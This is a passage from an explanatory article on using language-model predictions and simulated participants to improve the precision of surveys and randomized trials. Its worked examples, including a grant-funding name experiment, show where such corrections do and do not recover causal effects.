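With the full correction, the predictions help only if the correlation is above about 0.33. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ chosen from the data. Poor predictions get a weight near zero. In the example, λ = 1 gives the fully corrected 0.31 and λ = 0 gives the human-only 0.33.

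According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using predictions reduces the number of human outcomes needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the 400 decisions to about 256, but a correlation of 0.2 reduces them only to about 384.

People's answers in experiments are hard to predict, so adding simulated answers usually reduces the number of human participants needed only slightly. Jessica Hullman writes in *Validating language models as study participants* that, in existing demonstrations with human participants, simulated answers helped at most about as much as recruiting 15% more people, even when the simulated sample was far larger than the human one. The Swedish vaccination trial gave a similar figure.

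### Using predictions inside a randomized trial

An effect is a difference between two averages, so a trial needs a correction for each condition. Suppose a funder takes 400 proposals and randomly puts a man's name on 200 of them and a woman's name on the rest. A model predicts the chance of funding for all 400 under both names. Suppose also that a 2-point difference in predictions goes with a 1-point difference in real funding rates:

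| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Funded, among the 200 proposals with this name | 31% | 26% |
| Average prediction for those 200 | 42% | 41% |
| Average prediction for all 400 under this name | 40% | 43% |
| Adjusted funding rate | 30% | 27% |

By chance, the proposals given men's names were slightly stronger, so the adjustment lowers their rate by 1 point and raises the rate for proposals given women's names by 1 point. This shrinks the estimated penalty from 5 points to 3.

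The model's predictions are 3 points higher for women's names, but this doesn't affect the result. If its predictions for women's names were another 10 points higher, both predictions in the last column would rise by 10 and the difference between them would stay the same. The adjustment uses the model's information about which proposals are strong, but not its estimate of a name's effect.

Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, point out that this is ordinary regression adjustment, with the prediction as one more background variable. The regression estimates how much weight the predictions deserve, so in large samples it does no harm. They tested it on two experiments with 600 people each, which compared opt-in and opt-out wording for organ donation and green energy. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a long profile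 based on 500 earlier survey questions. The results, with effects in percentage points, were:

| | Organ donation: effect | Organ donation: variance | Green energy: effect | Green energy: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 4.4 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Predictions replace the missing potential outcomes | −27.8 | 49% lower | −19.6 | 13% lower |
| Full correction | 7.2 | 36% higher | 26.9 | 8% higher |
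| Regression adjustment | 4.4 | 2% lower | 24.7 | 14% lower |

The second row shows the estimate from "digital twins", simulated copies of the participants that predict the answer each person would have given in the other condition. This estimate has the lowest variance for organ donation, but its direction is wrong in both experiments. The correlation between predictions and choices was only about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy, so the full correction added noise.

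Conventional data can be more useful than a language model. In an experiment on an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while data on each user's earlier behaviour reduced it by 15.5%.

### CALM and free text

Language models have more to offer when a trial collected free text, which ordinary regressions can't use directly. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, propose a method called CALM for such trials:

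1. A language model reads each participant's recorded characteristics and free text, and predicts the outcome under each condition.
2. The researcher subtracts the average prediction for people with the same recorded characteristics. The remainder averages zero, so it can't bias the estimate.
3. The researcher weights the remainder by how closely it follows the real outcomes, separately for each condition and type of person.
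4. The weighted remainders adjust for chance differences between the groups.

Ruan and colleagues applied CALM to BRIGHTEN, a study that enrolled 2,193 American adults with symptoms of depression and randomly assigned them to different phone apps. Participants had written about why they joined and what they thought of the app. CALM gave narrower confidence intervals than the standard methods when the prompts included a few participants' results as examples. The estimated effect among Hispanic women was significant with CALM but not with the standard methods. The true effect in that group is unknown, and a significant result in one of several subgroups can be due to chance. In simulations based on the trial, where the true effect was known, CALM's intervals had close to the correct coverage and its estimates varied less than the standard methods' did.

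The examples in the prompt can cause bias because they come from the same trial. When Ruan and colleagues used predictions from these prompts as ordinary background variables in simulations, the bias grew with the number of examples. In the real trial, the same method gave a significantly negative effect, probably for the same reason. CALM instead takes the examples from a separate part of the sample and averages the predictions over many random sets of them.

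In the simulated data, the predictions followed the outcomes closely for American Indian and Alaska Native participants, and less closely for people whose race was recorded as "other". The precision gained from a language model can therefore differ by race, even within one trial.

### Models that have seen the outcomes

Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on three studies in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. When they asked it about defendants one at a time, it predicted that none would reoffend. So they asked it to compare pairs of cases, and used the number of times it chose each case as a background variable.

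The gains varied widely. In a trial of free access to journal articles, where the model read the abstracts, the gain for articles in *Science* was equivalent to having nearly 50% more articles. There was no gain in a study of reoffending among 1,003 defendants. In a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students, the gain was equivalent to having only 3% more students, because an earlier test already predicted their results well.

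Lowe and colleagues warn that the model may have learned the trial's outcomes from its training data. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the predictions don't depend on which condition each case was in, and remembered outcomes do. If a model repeated every recorded outcome exactly, a regression that holds its predictions fixed would estimate an effect of zero, for the same reason that online biographies mentioning a grant would hide the effect of the applicant's name.

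They found no sign of this. Ratings of qualities such as writing were more useful than direct predictions of citations, and when they asked the model which of four journals suited the *Science* articles, it chose *Science* only 12% of the time. But this evidence is indirect, because a model that has learned that an article is famous may also rate its writing more highly.

### Translating simulated answers into human ones

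The trial methods still need human participants in every condition. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by three researchers at Spotify, examines when simulated people could replace them in a new experiment. It treats the model's answer as a surrogate, a stand-in for an outcome the researcher doesn't observe.

The researcher first uses human data to learn a calibration function μ(C, Y*), the average human outcome for cases with the characteristics C and the simulated answer Y*. The researcher then runs the new experiment on simulated people only, and estimates the effect as

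E[ μ(C, Y*) | A = 1 ] − E[ μ(C, Y*) | A = 0 ].

The method can work even if the model's answers are too high or too low, because μ corrects for that, but it needs two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the human outcome is independent of the treatment given C and Y*. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human answers is the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

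Surrogacy is a strong assumption for names. Calibration can change the size of a model's response to a name, but it can't add one that is missing. Suppose reviewers take off 3 points for a woman's name. If the model ignores the name on a proposal, as some recent models nearly do, its answer is the same under both names, so the calibrated effect is zero. If the model instead favours women's names by 3 points, and each extra point in its predictions goes with 0.8 points in real funding, the calibrated effect is 2.4 points in favour of women.

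The researchers tested the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors different headlines at random. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions reduced the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten answers per headline, gave a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. After the two most flexible calibrations, the reductions were 0.079 and 0.072 points. The paper concludes that the remaining gap is within sampling error, but these estimates are still about a third smaller than the human effect. The calibration data also included human responses to other question headlines.

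Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the model's answers. If half of the relevant variation in single answers is noise, a linear calibration halves the estimated effect. Averaging ten answers per case raises the share of the effect recovered to 91%.

When human results exist for old treatments, a researcher can check for errors by comparing the calibrated average with the human average in each condition. However, a match does not show that the method will work for a new treatment. In one simulation, the researchers learned the calibration from two treatments and applied it to a third that affected people in a way the model's answers did not capture. The estimate was 0.14 below the true effect of 0.72.

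### Correcting a prediction and correcting an effect

All of these corrections bring the estimate closer to the human data, so the corrected estimate is causal only if an estimate from those data would be. Suppose the funder's records come from World 2, where reviewers ignore names but unrecorded interviews favour men. A researcher has model predictions for a large archive of applications and real decisions for a random sample of them, and corrects the predictions separately for men and women in each field.

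The corrected funding rates will be right and have valid confidence intervals, but they will show a 3-point gap in each field even though the name has no effect. The correction replaces predictions with recorded outcomes, Y, but estimating a causal effect requires the potential outcomes, Y(a). Debiased fine-tuning has the same limit because it can't recover a confounder that nobody recorded.

The Spotify researchers see a similar limit in training, since a model trained on logs of user behaviour without variation in treatment will match what users did, not what they would do under another treatment. They expect training on past experiments to work better, especially if the new treatment resembles the old ones.

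Observational outcomes are enough when the researcher wants only to measure a difference between groups. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines model predictions for many people with real survey answers from a smaller sample, which suits questions such as how many men and women hold an opinion. The researcher has to measure the errors separately for each group, because applying the same correction to both would leave the gap between them unchanged.

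The other situation is when the assumptions behind the adjustment formula hold, as in World 1, which has no interviews. The records then identify the effect of the name, and corrected predictions can help estimate it.

### What this leaves for race and gender

Researchers can randomize the name on an application to measure how a perceived attribute affects decision-makers, so an experiment can supply the human data. But a small experiment can't reliably detect effects of a realistic size. With 400 proposals, the 95% margin of error for the difference between men's and women's names is about 9 percentage points. Regression adjustment reduces it to about 8 if the model's predictions are as good as those for green energy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point penalty, the funder would need about 7,100 proposals without the model's predictions and 6,100 with them. Adding simulated proposals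 would not help much, because the model's predicted effect of the name cancels out.

A researcher could also use published experiments with fictitious applications to learn how the gap in a model's predictions relates to the gap in employers' responses, then apply that relationship to an occupation that nobody has tested. This works only if the occupations are comparable and the model's predictions respond to names in a way that reflects how employers respond. The researcher could check both conditions by leaving out one experiment at a time and predicting its result from the others. That check requires a model that did not learn the results in training, and enough experiments to tell a good prediction from a lucky one.

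No experiment on people can measure the total effect of being a woman or being Black. Researchers can use surveys to make the simulated gaps between groups match the real ones, but the surveys don't show how much of each gap the attribute caused.
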